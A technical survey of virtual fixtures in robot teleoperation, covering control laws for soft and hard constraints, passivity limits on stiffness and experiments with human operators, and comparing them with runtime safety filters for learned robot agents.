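# Soft and hard constraints on a learned agent's actions, and what virtual fixtures in teleoperation suggest about them

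## Virtual fixtures and runtime safety layers

A virtual fixture is a software constraint on the motion of a robot that a person is controlling. It can draw the person's hand toward a useful path, or push back when the tool comes near something it should not touch. Engineers have built virtual fixtures for surgery, assembly and work in dangerous places, mostly in teleoperation, where the person controls the robot from a distance. A runtime safety layer does a similar job for an agent that chooses its own actions. It checks each action the agent proposes before it is carried out, and allows, changes or blocks it. In both cases, the designer has to decide how firmly the constraint should hold when the person or agent pushes against it.

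Louis Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, introduced virtual fixtures by comparing them to a ruler. A ruler helps a person draw a straighter line faster, while watching the pencil less. It also acts as a barrier, because a knife that slips will run along its edge instead of into the work. Rosenberg proposed giving the operator of a distant robot similar help by adding computer-generated sensations to what the operator sees, hears and feels from the remote site. A virtual ruler has no mass, can pass through solid objects, and can be turned on or off at the touch of a button. King (2014), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Telerobotics*, mentions a forerunner of the idea, the "software jigs" that Sato and Hirai suggested for remote manipulation in 1987.

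### The peg experiments

Rosenberg, then a graduate student at Stanford, ran the first tests in the summer of 1992 at the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, on the Wright-Patterson base in Ohio. Each of the eight subjects wore an upper-body exoskeleton that measured arm movements, and looked through binocular optics at a video image of a board with holes in it. The board was behind the subject, on the other side of the laboratory, but appeared to be within reach. A robot arm at the board held a peg and copied the movements of the subject's right hand. The task was to move the peg from one hole to another as fast as possible.

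The exoskeleton could sense motion but could not push back, so the "virtual" surfaces in this experiment were real sheets of acrylic. They stood on a table in front of the subject, out of view, and the exoskeleton's handgrip bumped against them. To the subject, they seemed to stand in front of the distant board. Rosenberg chose acrylic to keep the limits of force-feedback hardware from affecting the results. This meant that the founding experiment tested only rigid surfaces, although Rosenberg mentioned springy and damped ones as possibilities.

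Rosenberg compared easy and hard moves using a measure from the psychologist Paul Fitts. The difficulty of a move, in bits, is log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance between the holes and W is the play between peg and hole. Moving a 1.5 cm peg 16 cm into a 2 cm hole has a difficulty of 6 bits, while moving the thinnest peg 4 cm has a difficulty of 2.68 bits. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives an index of performance in bits per second.

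The results for four of the eight fixtures are fairly representative. The times are means over all difficulty levels, and the baselines differ because the groups and test days differed.

| Fixture | Subjects | Without fixture | With fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal surface under the working hand | 8 | 1,622 ms | 1,344 ms |
| The same, plus a wall that narrows toward the target hole | 8 | 1,622 ms | 1,049 ms |
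| Surface for the idle left hand only | 6 | 1,272 ms | 1,078 ms |
| Funnel leading into the hole, plus a warning tone | 6 | 1,541 ms | 915 ms |

The last of these produced the usually quoted performance gain of up to 70%, which is the rise in the performance index from 2.76 to 4.69 bits per second. The subjects took about 41% less time. Practice probably accounts for some of this gain, because the subjects used the fixtures on successive days. By the sixth day, six of them needed only 1,272 ms without a fixture, and the 915 ms taken with the fixture is 28% less than that. Rosenberg repeated one fixture in most sessions to track this learning.

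The robot's software already confined the peg to a horizontal plane, so raising or lowering the hand did nothing, and the subjects knew this. A surface that prevented this useless motion still made them faster. Rosenberg's explanation was that the motion had still been taking up their attention, even after 144 practice trials. The surface for the left hand only let the subject feel where the board was, without guiding the peg. Adding the tone to the funnel cut the time from 1,039 to 915 ms. So a fixture helps a person in good part by supplying information, apart from any force that holds the hand back.

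A second report, Rosenberg's *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance* (1993), added a delay to the link between operator and robot. Without fixtures, six subjects lost 36% of their performance at a delay of 250 ms and 44% at 450 ms. With the best fixtures, Rosenberg measured no loss. The fixture is on the operator's side of the link, so the operator feels it immediately, even when the picture arrives late.

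### Kinds of fixture, kinds of device

Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, distinguish guidance fixtures, which help the person move along a preferred path or surface, from forbidden-region fixtures, which keep the robot out of part of the workspace. Rosenberg had earlier imagined a surgical fixture that did both. A pane of virtual glass passing through the patient's body would stop the scalpel from going below a certain depth, and a groove in the glass would steer the cut. Surgical roboticists also call both kinds of fixture "active constraints", as in the survey *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* by Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena (2014).

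A teleoperation system has two machines, the operator device in the person's hand and the remote robot that follows it (older papers call them "master" and "slave"). A virtual fixture may act on either. Other systems have only one machine, a robot that holds the same tool as the surgeon.

Devices also differ in what their motors control. An impedance-type device, such as the da Vinci surgical robot or most force-feedback handles, produces force. It has little friction and is easy to move. A fixture on such a device usually behaves like a spring, so the tool has to go slightly past the boundary before the fixture pushes back. An admittance-type device produces motion in proportion to the force it measures. It stays still when nobody pushes it and moves slowly under a light touch. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the Steady-Hand Robot, which Johns Hopkins University built for microsurgery.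 A fixture on this type of device can leave out the part of the motion that goes in the wrong direction.

King defines a hard fixture as one the person cannot violate and a soft fixture as one the person can overcome with enough effort, and places both on a single scale of compliance, with hard fixtures at the extreme. The usual measure is stiffness, the resisting force per unit of penetration, which is the distance past the boundary.

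A designer might build a safety barrier that the user can push through because the barrier is only as accurate as the map it is based on. If a fixture's geometry comes from cameras, it can be wrong because of their resolution or calibration, the lighting, or a blocked view. A surgeon can see that tissue has shifted since the scan, while the software may have no record of the shift. Abbott and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may have to leave the user enough control to compensate for a misplaced fixture. They are less sure about forbidden regions, and remark that an admittance-type forbidden region that lets the tool in is, in a sense, not a forbidden region at all.

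Researchers still prefer to leave the operator a way out of the fixture. In *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations*, Mühlbauer, Piacentino and colleagues (2026) had operators record a few points for a cut on a research version of the da Vinci. The fixture guides strongly near those points, more gently farther away, and not at all beyond a certain distance, so that the operator can do things the fixture does not model.

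King also raised the "nagging question" of why, if engineers can model a task well enough to build a helpful fixture, they don't let the robot do the task by itself. The answer in 2014 was that robots lacked the skill. Learned controllers now do some of these tasks, and when they do, no operator has a hand on the device to push back.

### A safety layer for a learned agent

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety layer for robot arms. Cameras map the objects on a table, and a large language model lists the positions around them that would be unsafe for whatever the gripper is holding. If the gripper is holding a cup of water and there is an open laptop on the table, the list includes "above the laptop". The software turns each entry into a region of space that the gripper has to stay out of.

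From then on the layer runs 45 times a second. It receives a proposed action, such as a command to move left at a certain speed, and compares it with the permitted set, meaning the actions or states that the layer allows according to its own model of the scene. If the two are compatible, the command can go through unchanged. If the command would carry the cup over the laptop, the layer computes the closest command that respects the constraints, and the arm carries that out instead. The executed action is what the arm actually does. If the gripper holds a dry sponge instead of the cup, the arm can move over the laptop again.

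In separate trials, Brunke and colleagues ran the same layer on commands from a person teleoperating the arm and on commands from a learned policy, a trained network that turns what the robot senses into movements. The layer does the same calculation whichever one sent the command. With a human operator, it closely resembles a forbidden-region fixture, except that it corrects the robot's motion and does not push on the operator's hand.

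Roboticists usually call such a layer a safety filter. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a monitor joined to a mechanism that can intervene, and notes that an alarm alone cannot prevent anything. Most filters are hard constraints. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters use binary logic to select either the agent's action or their own. An agent that works on a computer can have the same kind of layer between the command it proposes and the command the computer runs.

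### The permitted set and the safe set

The layer's model defines the permitted set, which only approximates the safe set, the states that are in fact acceptable. (Control theory papers often use "safe set" for both.) Where the two sets differ, the layer can fail in one of two ways. Over-blocking means stopping or changing an action that would have been safe. If the cup has a tight lid but the model represents it only as a "cup of water", the arm takes an unnecessary detour around the laptop. Escape means that an executed action takes the system out of the safe set, as when the cameras miss a second laptop and the arm carries the cup over it.

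Brunke and colleagues' measurements show how much the two sets differ. In teleoperated trials, they compared no filter, a filter that only prevents collisions and breaches of the robot's own limits, and the full filter with the language model's rules. With a cup of water in a scene with a laptop and books, the arm was violating at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with the collision filter. The collision filter enforced its permitted set, but that set included the air above the laptop, so making the filter stiffer would not have lowered the figure.

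With the full filter, violations fell to zero in every scene. Violations were counted against the rules that the language model had generated, so this result shows only that the layer kept the arm inside the permitted set. To check how well the rules matched reality, the researchers used a set of more than 50 constraints with known answers. The better of two ways of prompting the model reached 99% recall and 60% precision, meaning that it missed almost none of the rules that belonged on the list, but about four in ten of the rules it produced did not belong there. A layer with those rules will seldom let a listed hazard through, but will fairly often block actions it should allow. The other way of prompting had 78% recall and 29% precision.

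For a given model of the scene, though, a designer usually has to accept more of one failure to reduce the other. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) quantifies this trade-off in a task with a moving ball, for filters that judge actions from a network's compressed description of the scene. Loosening one such filter from its strictest calibration to its loosest cuts the share of safe actions it refuses from 28% to 4.4%, but raises the tolerated rate of accepted hazards. A better description can reduce refusals without raising that rate. At one fixed setting for hazards, a filter mostly refused 26% to 34% of safe actions with one description of the scene, and 14% to 18% with another.

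A mathematical proof does not remove the difference between the two sets, because its guarantee covers only the permitted set, under the model's assumptions. The guarantee may not even apply to the filter that engineers install. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter alongside the agent. This learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so the paper does not extend the ideal filter's guarantee to the deployed controller.

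Like a virtual fixture, a safety layer has a boundary that is partly in the wrong place. Designers dealt with this in fixtures by making them soft, so that a person who feels the resistance can look again and push through if the map is wrong. A learned agent sends commands without physical effort, and it may not cope well with being corrected. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They observed that a filter's corrections can drive the robot into states that its training hardly covered, where it fails at the task. A softer layer would correct such an agent less, but it would also let more of its mistakes through. It is unclear whether the stiffness that works for a person's hand would also work for a learned agent.

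## How a fixture gives way, and what limits its stiffness

A "soft" fixture can respond to a push in different ways. The tool may sink in a little and stop, creep inward for as long as the push lasts, or stay still until the push is strong enough. Engineers produce these behaviors with four different control laws. The response to a steady push follows from the formulas, but experiments are needed to find out which law people work best with. The formulas also show that a wall made from a computer and a motor starts to shake if it is too stiff, which limits how hard a designer can make it.

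### Four laws of yielding

The most familiar fixture is a simulated spring. If x is the penetration, the fixture pushes back with the force

F = Kx

where K is the stiffness. Outside the forbidden region it does nothing. Under a steady push f, the tool goes in until the two forces balance, at x = f/K, and stays there. Doubling K halves the penetration but never brings it to zero. Designers usually add a damper, which resists in proportion to speed. This slows the tool on its way in and leaves the final depth unchanged.

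On an admittance-type device, a designer can slow the tool down instead of pushing it back. With no fixture, the tool's velocity is v = kf, where k is a fixed gain. A guidance fixture splits the operator's force into a part along the preferred direction and a part across it, and multiplies the part across by an admittance ratio c between 0 and 1:

v = k(f_along + c · f_across)

At c = 0 the robot ignores sideways pushes, and at c = 1 there is no fixture. In *Vision-assisted control for manipulation using virtual fixtures* (2004), Bettini, Marayong and colleagues built both hard and soft guidance on admittance control, for work at millimeter to micrometer scales.

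A steady sideways push moves the tool at the constant speed ckf, so the tool never settles at any depth. A small ratio makes the drift slow, but an operator who pushes for long enough can move the tool any distance from the path. When the push stops, the tool stays where it is. Abbott and colleagues recompute the preferred direction from the robot's position relative to the path, so a designer can tilt that direction back toward the path after a deviation, but the operator still has to push for the tool to return.

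In teleoperation, the hand and the robot do not have to be in the same place, which allows another kind of softness. The remote robot follows a proxy, a point that exists only in software. In free space the proxy copies the operator device exactly. Past the boundary, the software multiplies its motion by a factor s between 0 and 1:

x_robot = s · x_hand

This formula relates two positions and contains no force, so the response to a steady push depends on what holds the operator device back. Suppose a servo pulls the device toward the remote robot's position, as in one of Abbott and colleagues' controllers, and acts like a spring of stiffness C. A steady push f balances the servo when C(1 − s) · x_hand = f. The robot then settles at a fixed depth, as it would against a spring wall of stiffness C(1 − s)/s. With s = 0, the robot stops at the boundary however far the hand moves past it. Park,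 Howe and Torchiana used this hard version in 2001 for robotic heart surgery. Becker, MacLachlan and colleagues (2011), in *Handheld micromanipulation with vision-based virtual fixtures*, made soft fixtures by scaling motion in a handheld tool and took the geometry from live microscope video.

The proxy acts on the remote robot, while a spring wall can act on either the robot or the operator's device. Abbott and colleagues found that fixtures on the remote robot are best at keeping it out of the forbidden region when something jostles it, and that fixtures on the operator's device are best at resisting the operator's commands, intended or not.

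The last of the four laws uses a threshold. Kikuuwe, Takesue and Fujimoto (2008), in *A Control Framework to Generate Nonenergy-Storing Virtual Fixtures*, wanted a wall that is hard against accidents and passable on purpose, for cases in which the computer that places the wall is not fully reliable. They modeled it on plasticity, the property of a material that holds its shape under a small load and deforms permanently under a large one. A heavy box on a carpet behaves similarly. The resisting force always opposes the motion and has one of two sizes:

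F_resist = R when the tool moves deeper into the region, and F in any other direction

Here R is the yield force, and F is a much smaller friction that steadies the hand. Under a steady push below R, the tool does not move. Above R, the fixture gives way, and its resistance stays at R whatever the speed or depth, so the rest of the push accelerates the tool. On a device that simulates a mass of 2 kg with a yield force of 20 N, a push of 25 N leaves 5 N to accelerate the tool. If the operator kept pushing that hard, the tool would travel 50 mm in the first fifth of a second.

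The table compares the laws under a steady inward push of 10 N, with round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Law | Setting | Depth after 1 s | Depth after 10 s | When the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring wall | K = 1,000 N/m | 10 mm | 10 mm | Tool returns to the boundary |
| Admittance ratio | 10 mm/s per newton, ratio 0.1 | 10 mm | 100 mm | Tool stays at the depth it reached |
| Scaled proxy | Factor 0.5, servo of 1,000 N/m | 10 mm (hand at 20 mm) | 10 mm | Hand and robot return |
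| Yield force | 20 N | 0 mm | 0 mm | Tool stays at the boundary |

Three of these fixtures look equally soft after one second but behave quite differently over the next nine seconds. Kikuuwe and colleagues regard drift as the main disadvantage of the admittance law, since small, slow penetrations are inevitable even when the user does not intend them. They also expect a yield force to be easier for the user to interpret, because the user can press lightly in some direction and feel whether the fixture holds before the tool moves. Under the admittance law, the user finds out only by moving the tool. Some of these laws have counterparts in safety filters, where a penalty for violating a constraint can act like a spring or a yield force.

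### Why stored energy matters

Pushing a tool into a spring wall takes work, which the spring stores as energy. The stored energy is ½Kx², or f²/(2K) for a steady push f. In the table's example this is 0.05 joules. If the operator lets go and nothing else absorbs the energy, that is enough for a handle with an effective mass of 100 grams to be moving at 1 meter per second when it gets back to the boundary.

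A soft fixture that acts like a spring causes a problem for the people it is supposed to help. If a surgeon decides that the boundary is misplaced and pushes through it to work on the other side, the spring keeps pulling the tool back, and the blade moves if the surgeon's grip relaxes. Kikuuwe and colleagues point out that capping the spring's force does not solve this, because the wall still pulls the tool toward its surface for as long as the tool is inside, even when the user is already moving it out.

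A stiffer spring stores less energy for a given force, because the stored energy is f²/(2K), but more for a given depth. If the surgeon needs to reach a point 10 mm behind the boundary, doubling the stiffness doubles both the force needed and the energy the spring can return. Greater stiffness therefore helps when an operator pushes on the boundary by accident, but makes things worse when the operator has good reason to cross it.

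The admittance law and the yield force avoid this, because their resistance opposes motion in any direction and can only take energy out of the tool. But neither can return a stray tool to the boundary, which a spring does using the same stored energy that makes the spring dangerous. A tool that has slipped through a plastic fixture stays on the wrong side until the user brings it back.

Simulating a yield force is harder than the formula suggests. Friction reverses when the motion reverses, and on a tool at rest it takes whatever value balances the push. A program that measures velocity and computes friction from it will read tiny velocities of alternating sign around zero, and the handle will buzz. Kikuuwe and colleagues avoid this by using a proxy. On an impedance-type device, a stiff virtual spring and damper connect the proxy to the real tool, and the program does the following every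 millisecond:

1. It calculates p*, the position the proxy would take if the fixture offered no resistance.
2. It works out how far from p* the fixture's resistance could hold the proxy. Against inward motion this distance is R/κ, where κ is the combined stiffness of the virtual spring and damper over one time step.
3. It moves the proxy to the point within that range that is nearest to the proxy's previous position.

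If the proxy's previous position is still within range, the proxy does not move, and the wall holds. If the push is stronger than R, the range has shifted away from that position, and the proxy moves just far enough to reach the nearest edge of the range. The program does not need to determine which way the tool is moving.

The virtual spring stores at most R²/(2K) of energy, however deep the tool goes. Kikuuwe and colleagues tried the method on a PHANTOM Omni, a small desktop device with a stylus, with a yield force R of 3 N and a virtual spring stiffness K of 1 N/mm, which gives a limit of 4.5 millijoules. An ordinary spring wall of the same stiffness would store 450 millijoules at a depth of 30 mm. In the recordings, the motors took energy out of the hand's motion except for short moments when the experimenter began to relax. These trials show that the law works as designed on a real device,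 but they did not compare it with other fixtures, and studies of how people perform with it were left to later work.

On their other device, an admittance-type arm with a yield force of 20 N, a tool that hit the surface at speed went a few millimeters past it, as the formula predicts, even though the experimenter never pushed hard enough to break through. The program simulated a mass of 2 kg, and stopping a mass M moving at velocity v within one time step T takes a force of Mv/T. At 100 mm per second and a step of 1 ms, that is 200 N, ten times what the fixture could provide. Anything faster than 10 mm per second could pass through the boundary. The threshold on the desktop device was 1.2 meters per second, so it did not have this problem.

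Kikuuwe and colleagues solved this by keeping the proxy on the surface for a few time steps after contact, whatever the force. For those few milliseconds the wall can resist more than its yield force, and the user feels a distinct knock. With a wait of 15 steps, the tool no longer went through the curved surface. A wait of a second or more would feel wrong, because the user would push against a solid wall that suddenly gave way. *Continuous Impulsive Force Controller for Forbidden-Region Virtual Fixtures* (Hennekens, Constantinescu and Steinbuch, 2008) adds short impulses to an ordinary spring-damper wall for a similar purpose. The impulses cancel the tool's velocity into the region, so it penetrates less than it would with the spring and damper alone.

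### The ceiling on stiffness

A real spring stores energy but does not create any. It gives back at most what somebody put in. Engineers call such an object passive. If f is the force on a device and v its velocity, both counted as positive when energy flows in, a device that starts with no stored energy is passive when

∫₀ᵗ f(τ)v(τ) dτ ≥ 0 for every time t.

In *Stability of Haptic Displays*, Weir and Colgate explain why passivity matters to designers of haptic displays, which are devices that let a person feel simulated objects. Two passive systems joined together are always stable. People stay steady when they handle ordinary passive objects, so engineers usually treat the hand as passive too, at least at frequencies too high for voluntary movement. If the wall is also passive, the designer does not have to analyze every user and every grip. Even small oscillations are worth preventing,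 because touch is extremely sensitive to vibration between 100 and 1,000 cycles per second.

A spring simulated by a computer can return more energy than the user puts into it, so it is not automatically passive. The computer measures the tool's position at intervals, calculates a force, and has the motor hold that force until the next measurement. As the tool moves into the wall, the held force matches an earlier, shallower position and is too weak, while on the way out it matches a deeper position and is too strong. If nothing absorbs the surplus energy, the handle can bounce in and out of the wall indefinitely.

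Weir and Colgate estimate the surplus with a short calculation. Let T be the time between measurements. A tool moving at velocity v travels vT in that time, and the energy leak is about ½K(vT)². Meanwhile the mechanism's own viscous friction, with coefficient b, absorbs bv²T. The friction has to absorb at least as much as leaks:

½Kv²T² ≤ bv²T, and therefore K ≤ 2b/T

The velocity cancels, so the limit is the same for slow and fast movements. Colgate and Schenkel had derived the full condition in the 1990s, for a wall that also contains a simulated damper:

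b > KT/2 + |B|

In this condition, b is the physical damping of the mechanism, K the stiffness of the simulated wall, T the sampling period and B the simulated damping. For a device with b = 1 N·s/m and no simulated damping, K has to stay below 2,000 N/m if the computer updates the force every millisecond, and a push of 10 N then takes the tool at least 5 mm into the forbidden region. If the computer updates every 10 milliseconds, K has to stay below 200 N/m, and the same push takes the tool in at least 50 mm, probably too far for the wall to be useful in surgery. A filter that checks an agent's actions at intervals faces a similar limit.

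Simulated damping appears on the same side of the condition as stiffness, so adding it lowers the maximum stiffness. In the example with a 1 ms period, setting B to 0.5 N·s/m halves that maximum to 1,000 N/m. Only physical damping raises it, so to make a wall feel harder, the engineer has to make the handle more sluggish, for instance by attaching a real damper. In free space, the computer can offset some of the extra drag by simulating negative damping.

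In *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound* (2024), Roberts, Moore and Colgate found that one step of the proof lacked a proper justification. They supplied the missing argument, and the result still holds. They also put the general bound into a simpler form, extended it to some walls with a time delay, and dropped the assumption that the operator is fully passive. If the operator adds a limited amount of energy, the bound needs only a slight change.

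Sampling is only one source of surplus energy. Most devices measure position with an optical encoder, which registers movement in steps of some size Δ, so the tool can move by almost Δ without the computer noticing. In a spring, that corresponds to an unrecorded energy of ½KΔ². Dry friction, which resists with a constant force f_c, absorbs f_c·Δ over the same distance. Abbott and Okamura (2005), in *Effects of position quantization and sampling rate on virtual-wall passivity*, included both effects and arrived at

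K ≤ min(2b/T, 2f_c/Δ)

With dry friction of 0.1 N and encoder steps of 0.02 mm, the second term is 10,000 N/m, so the sampling rate would still limit the example device to 2,000 N/m. Sampling was also the tighter limit in Abbott and Okamura's apparatus, where the two terms differed by almost a factor of 100. Their experiments confirmed that a wall can fail in two separate ways, either by becoming truly unstable or by producing sensations in the hand that a real wall would not.

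Faster sampling allows a stiffer fixture but makes velocity harder to measure. If a program estimates velocity by dividing the last change in position by the sampling period T, its estimate can change only in jumps of Δ/T, where Δ is the smallest position step the sensor can measure. With steps of 0.02 mm, the jump is 20 mm per second at a 1 ms period and 200 mm per second at 0.1 ms. Any simulated damper turns these jumps into jolts. Filtering smooths them out but adds a delay, which is itself destabilizing.

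### Trying to make the wall shake

Passivity guarantees stability whatever passive object holds the handle, including objects unlike any human arm. A designer who relies on it may therefore make a fixture less stiff than it could safely be with a human user. Abbott and colleagues tested how much stiffness is lost, using a teleoperation system that moved along one axis and had a forbidden-region fixture on the operator device. They asked two "malicious" users, one with large hands and one with small hands, to make the fixture unstable with any grip or movement they could think of. At sampling rates between 200 and 500 times a second, each user looked for the stiffest wall they could not make shake.

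The researchers compared the results with the passivity limit and with a limit predicted by a model of the worst user they considered possible. The model allowed considerably stiffer walls than passivity did, so passivity is stricter than stability with a real hand requires. The users were trying to destabilize the wall, which makes this a better test than an ordinary trial, where users might just not happen to do so. Still, two people's failure to destabilize a wall along one axis is much weaker evidence than a proof. The model's limit also depends on the accuracy of its assumptions about what a hand can do.

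A formula that Miandashti and Tavakoli (2014) cite from earlier experimental work shows what the hand contributes. It adds the operator's own damping b_h and stiffness k_h to the condition:

b + B + b_h > (K + k_h)T/2

A relaxed, fleshy grip absorbs energy and helps keep the wall stable, while a stiff arm makes it less stable. Simulated damping also helps here, although it lowered the stiffness limit in the passivity condition. *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* (Tebaldi, Onfiani and Biagiotti, 2025) models a typical hand with a damping of 0.68 N·s/m and a stiffness of 150 N/m. With that hand on the device from the earlier example, the maximum stiffness at a 1 ms period rises from 2,000 to about 3,200 N/m, and the 10 N push moves 3.1 mm into the wall instead of 5 mm.

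In *Stability Boundary for Haptic Rendering*, Hulin, Preusche and Hirzinger calculated the exact stability boundary for a handle that nobody is holding, which they regard as the worst case for an impedance-type device. If the handle has no physical damping, no virtual wall, however soft, satisfies the passivity condition. But they found that with well-chosen simulated damping, a wall can be stable at a stiffness of up to about 0.69 m/T², where m is the handle's mass and T is the sampling period. For a mass of 100 grams and a period of 1 ms, that is more than 68,000 N/m.

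A delay of a single time step reduces this to about 14,500 N/m. A comparable real device measured only about 3,500 N/m, which Hulin and colleagues attribute mainly to the lag of its velocity filter. They also found that with any delay, the original passivity condition permits some unstable walls. So the condition can be far too strict for an ideal device, but a delay anywhere between the measurement and the motor is enough to make it too lenient.

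Outside the passive region, a wall can also be stable only up to a certain speed. Weir and Colgate describe settings at which dry friction absorbs the surplus energy when the handle moves slowly but not when it moves faster. Testing such a wall with gentle presses will not reveal the instability.

### Ways around the ceiling

Besides adding a damper, engineers can have the software track the energy going in and out of the device. Hulin and colleagues describe a controller by Hannaford and others that adds damping only after the device has generated surplus energy, so the handle is not sluggish the rest of the time. Engineers can also make the device feel heavier. *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems* (2025) reports that a robot arm's controller could simulate a wall of 10,000 N/m instead of 3,000 N/m while staying passive, if it also gave the arm a larger apparent mass. The operator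 then has to move that larger mass to reach the wall. The largest mass that still allowed stable free motion was 19 kg.

Faulring (2006) describes a hand controller that blocks motion mechanically instead of simulating a spring. Its continuously variable transmissions can shift to an infinite gear ratio, so the handle cannot move in the blocked direction however hard the operator pushes. Only the strength of the structure limits the stiffness. However, the device cannot accelerate as quickly, because its transmissions slip under too much force.

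Admittance-type robots come close to this with ordinary gears, because the operator cannot push the joints out of position. Abbott and colleagues describe fixtures on these robots as capable of infinite stiffness, but the links and joints still bend. In an experiment they report, a physical spring between the motorized stage and the tool imitated a flexible arm. The stage could stop exactly at the boundary while the tool continued past it. In trials with eight users, the researchers kept the tool from crossing by shifting the boundary to leave a margin for the robot's momentum and the dynamics of the hand.

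Proofs of passivity are still a standard part of new fixture designs. *Postural Virtual Fixtures for Ergonomic Physical Interactions with Supernumerary Robotic Bodies* (2026) proves that the system's energy never grows faster than the person supplies it. Since a person's push has finite energy, the distance between the robot and the proxy it follows stays bounded. The proof treats time as continuous, so it doesn't account for the energy leak caused by sampling.

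Tebaldi and colleagues investigated why robots with such proofs still vibrate. Their fixture confines a proxy to a curve, and a seven-jointed arm follows the proxy while a person pushes a handle at the end of the arm. The proxy behaves like a bead on a wire, with a simulated mass m and damping b:

m · dv/dt + b · v = the part of the person's push that points along the curve

In their model the system is always stable if the arm responds instantly and its motors have no speed limit. With a delay and a limit on motor speed, it can settle into a steady oscillation. The real arm did this at about 30 cycles per second when the simulated mass was 0.3 kg and the damping 0.5 N·s/m, but not at 0.9 kg and 1.5 N·s/m. The oscillation ran along the curve, in the direction the fixture is supposed to leave free, so a designer who checks only the wall's stiffness would not find it.

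Designers want light settings because they are pleasant to use. Earlier studies, all of free movement without a fixture, disagreed about whether to suppress vibration by raising the mass or the damping. In Tebaldi and colleagues' analysis and measurements, damping had the largest effect and mass the smallest. They then varied both with speed. At low speed, most of the person's effort goes into accelerating the mass, so they kept the mass low and the damping high. At high speed, most of it goes into overcoming the damping, so they lowered the damping and raised the mass. Constant settings on the edge of instability required an average push of 0.28 N. Raising both settings by half, for safety, increased this to 0.38 N. Varying the settings with speed around these raised values brought the average back to 0.28 N, and the settings stayed outside the unstable range throughout.

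## What soft and hard settings did for human operators

Stability puts an upper limit on stiffness, but a stable fixture can still be too stiff or too soft for the person using it. To find a good setting, researchers have people do the same task at several settings and record their time, error and effort. The results depend a lot on whether the fixture pulls toward where the person needs to go.

### On the path and off it

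Marayong, Bettini and Okamura tested guidance of different strengths on the Steady-Hand Robot in *Effect of virtual fixture compliance on human-machine cooperative manipulation* (2002). The person and the robot held the same tool, so this was not teleoperation. The person traced a sine curve 0.39 mm thick and 35 mm in amplitude while a guidance fixture favored motion along it.

The researchers varied the admittance ratio, the share of sideways motion that the fixture lets through. Suppose someone pushes at 45 degrees to the path. With a ratio of 1, the tool also moves at 45 degrees. With a ratio of 0.6 it moves at 31 degrees, with 0.3 at 17 degrees, and with 0 straight along the path.

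Okamura and Chang (2003) describe the two experiments in *Haptics for Human-Machine Interaction at The Johns Hopkins University*. In one, five people traced the curve three times at each of eleven ratios from 0 to 1, with instructions to weigh speed and accuracy equally. Time and error both decreased roughly linearly as the ratio fell. Okamura and Chang had expected this because the robot's sideways speed is proportional to the ratio.

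In the other experiment, eight people did three tasks at ratios of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. One was the same tracing task as before. The other two added a circle with a 10 mm radius, centered on the middle of the curve. In off-path targeting, the person had to leave the curve, reach a target on the edge of the circle and come back. In avoidance, the person had to go around the circle instead of through it. The fixture still favored the original curve in both tasks, so the person had to work against it. Abbott and colleagues regard these two tasks as models of a misplaced fixture that the user wants to override.

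On the curve, more guidance reduced error but did not significantly improve time, and a ratio of 0 was not significantly more accurate than 0.3. Off the curve, more guidance made people slower. In the targeting task, however, people with soft guidance (0.6) took about as long as people with none, and only stronger settings caused a delay. A ratio of exactly 0 never lets the tool leave the curve under the formula, so an off-path task requires a ratio above 0.

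If time and error matter equally, Okamura and Chang recommend a ratio of about 0.6 for general use. In the tracing task, time and error both changed linearly with the ratio, so their weighted sum was lowest at one end of the range, 0. The recommended 0.6 is therefore not a measured optimum, and presumably reflects the tasks that take people off the path. Marayong and colleagues describe an algorithm that chooses the setting by weighing time against accuracy and constraint against freedom, and different weights would give a different number. Okamura and Chang note that error matters more than time in surgery, which favors a lower ratio.

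The experiments provide limited evidence about misplaced fixtures, for two reasons. The subjects knew exactly when to disregard the guidance, because leaving the curve was part of the task. In the avoidance task, the researchers recorded only the time taken, so the results do not show how often subjects strayed into the circle.

### Forbidden regions that the operator knows about

Giving way is more serious for a forbidden-region fixture, where the tool may cut something, than for a guidance fixture, where the operator loses some accuracy. In *Virtual Fixture Architectures for Telemanipulation* (2003), Abbott and Okamura compared soft and hard forbidden regions on a simple teleoperation system made of two motorized paddles, each turning on a single joint. The user moved one paddle, and the other followed and pressed against a sponge.

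The experiment used four levels of fixture: none, soft, hard and infinitely stiff. A soft fixture was a spring wall that pushed back with roughly 1.7 N per millimeter on the operator device, based on the motor's calibration. A hard fixture was five times as stiff and felt almost rigid. An infinitely stiff fixture was a scaled proxy with a factor of 0. The operator device could have no fixture, a soft one or a hard one, and the remote robot could have none, a soft one or an infinitely stiff one, which gives nine combinations.

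Abbott and Okamura tried each combination with four ways of linking the two machines. In all four, the remote robot followed the hand's position. The operator device could follow the robot's position, reproduce the contact force the robot measured, do both, or do neither.

Six users did two tasks. In one, they had to touch the sponge without denting it, as if working right next to tissue they must not enter. In the other, they had to press 4 mm into the sponge, to the fixture's boundary, as if cutting to a set depth. Each user did each task three times with every combination of nine fixtures and four links, for a total of 1,296 trials.

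The researchers scored the trials on three measures, all based on distances:

- **Tracking** is how closely the remote robot's position matches the hand's.
- **Safety** is how well the system keeps the remote robot out of the forbidden region.
- **Submittance** is how much control the user keeps over the remote robot while it is pressing on something, and so how easily the user can override the fixture.

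Tracking was poor when the remote robot had an infinitely stiff fixture and the operator's device had none, because the robot stopped at the boundary while the operator's hand kept moving. The other combinations did about equally well.

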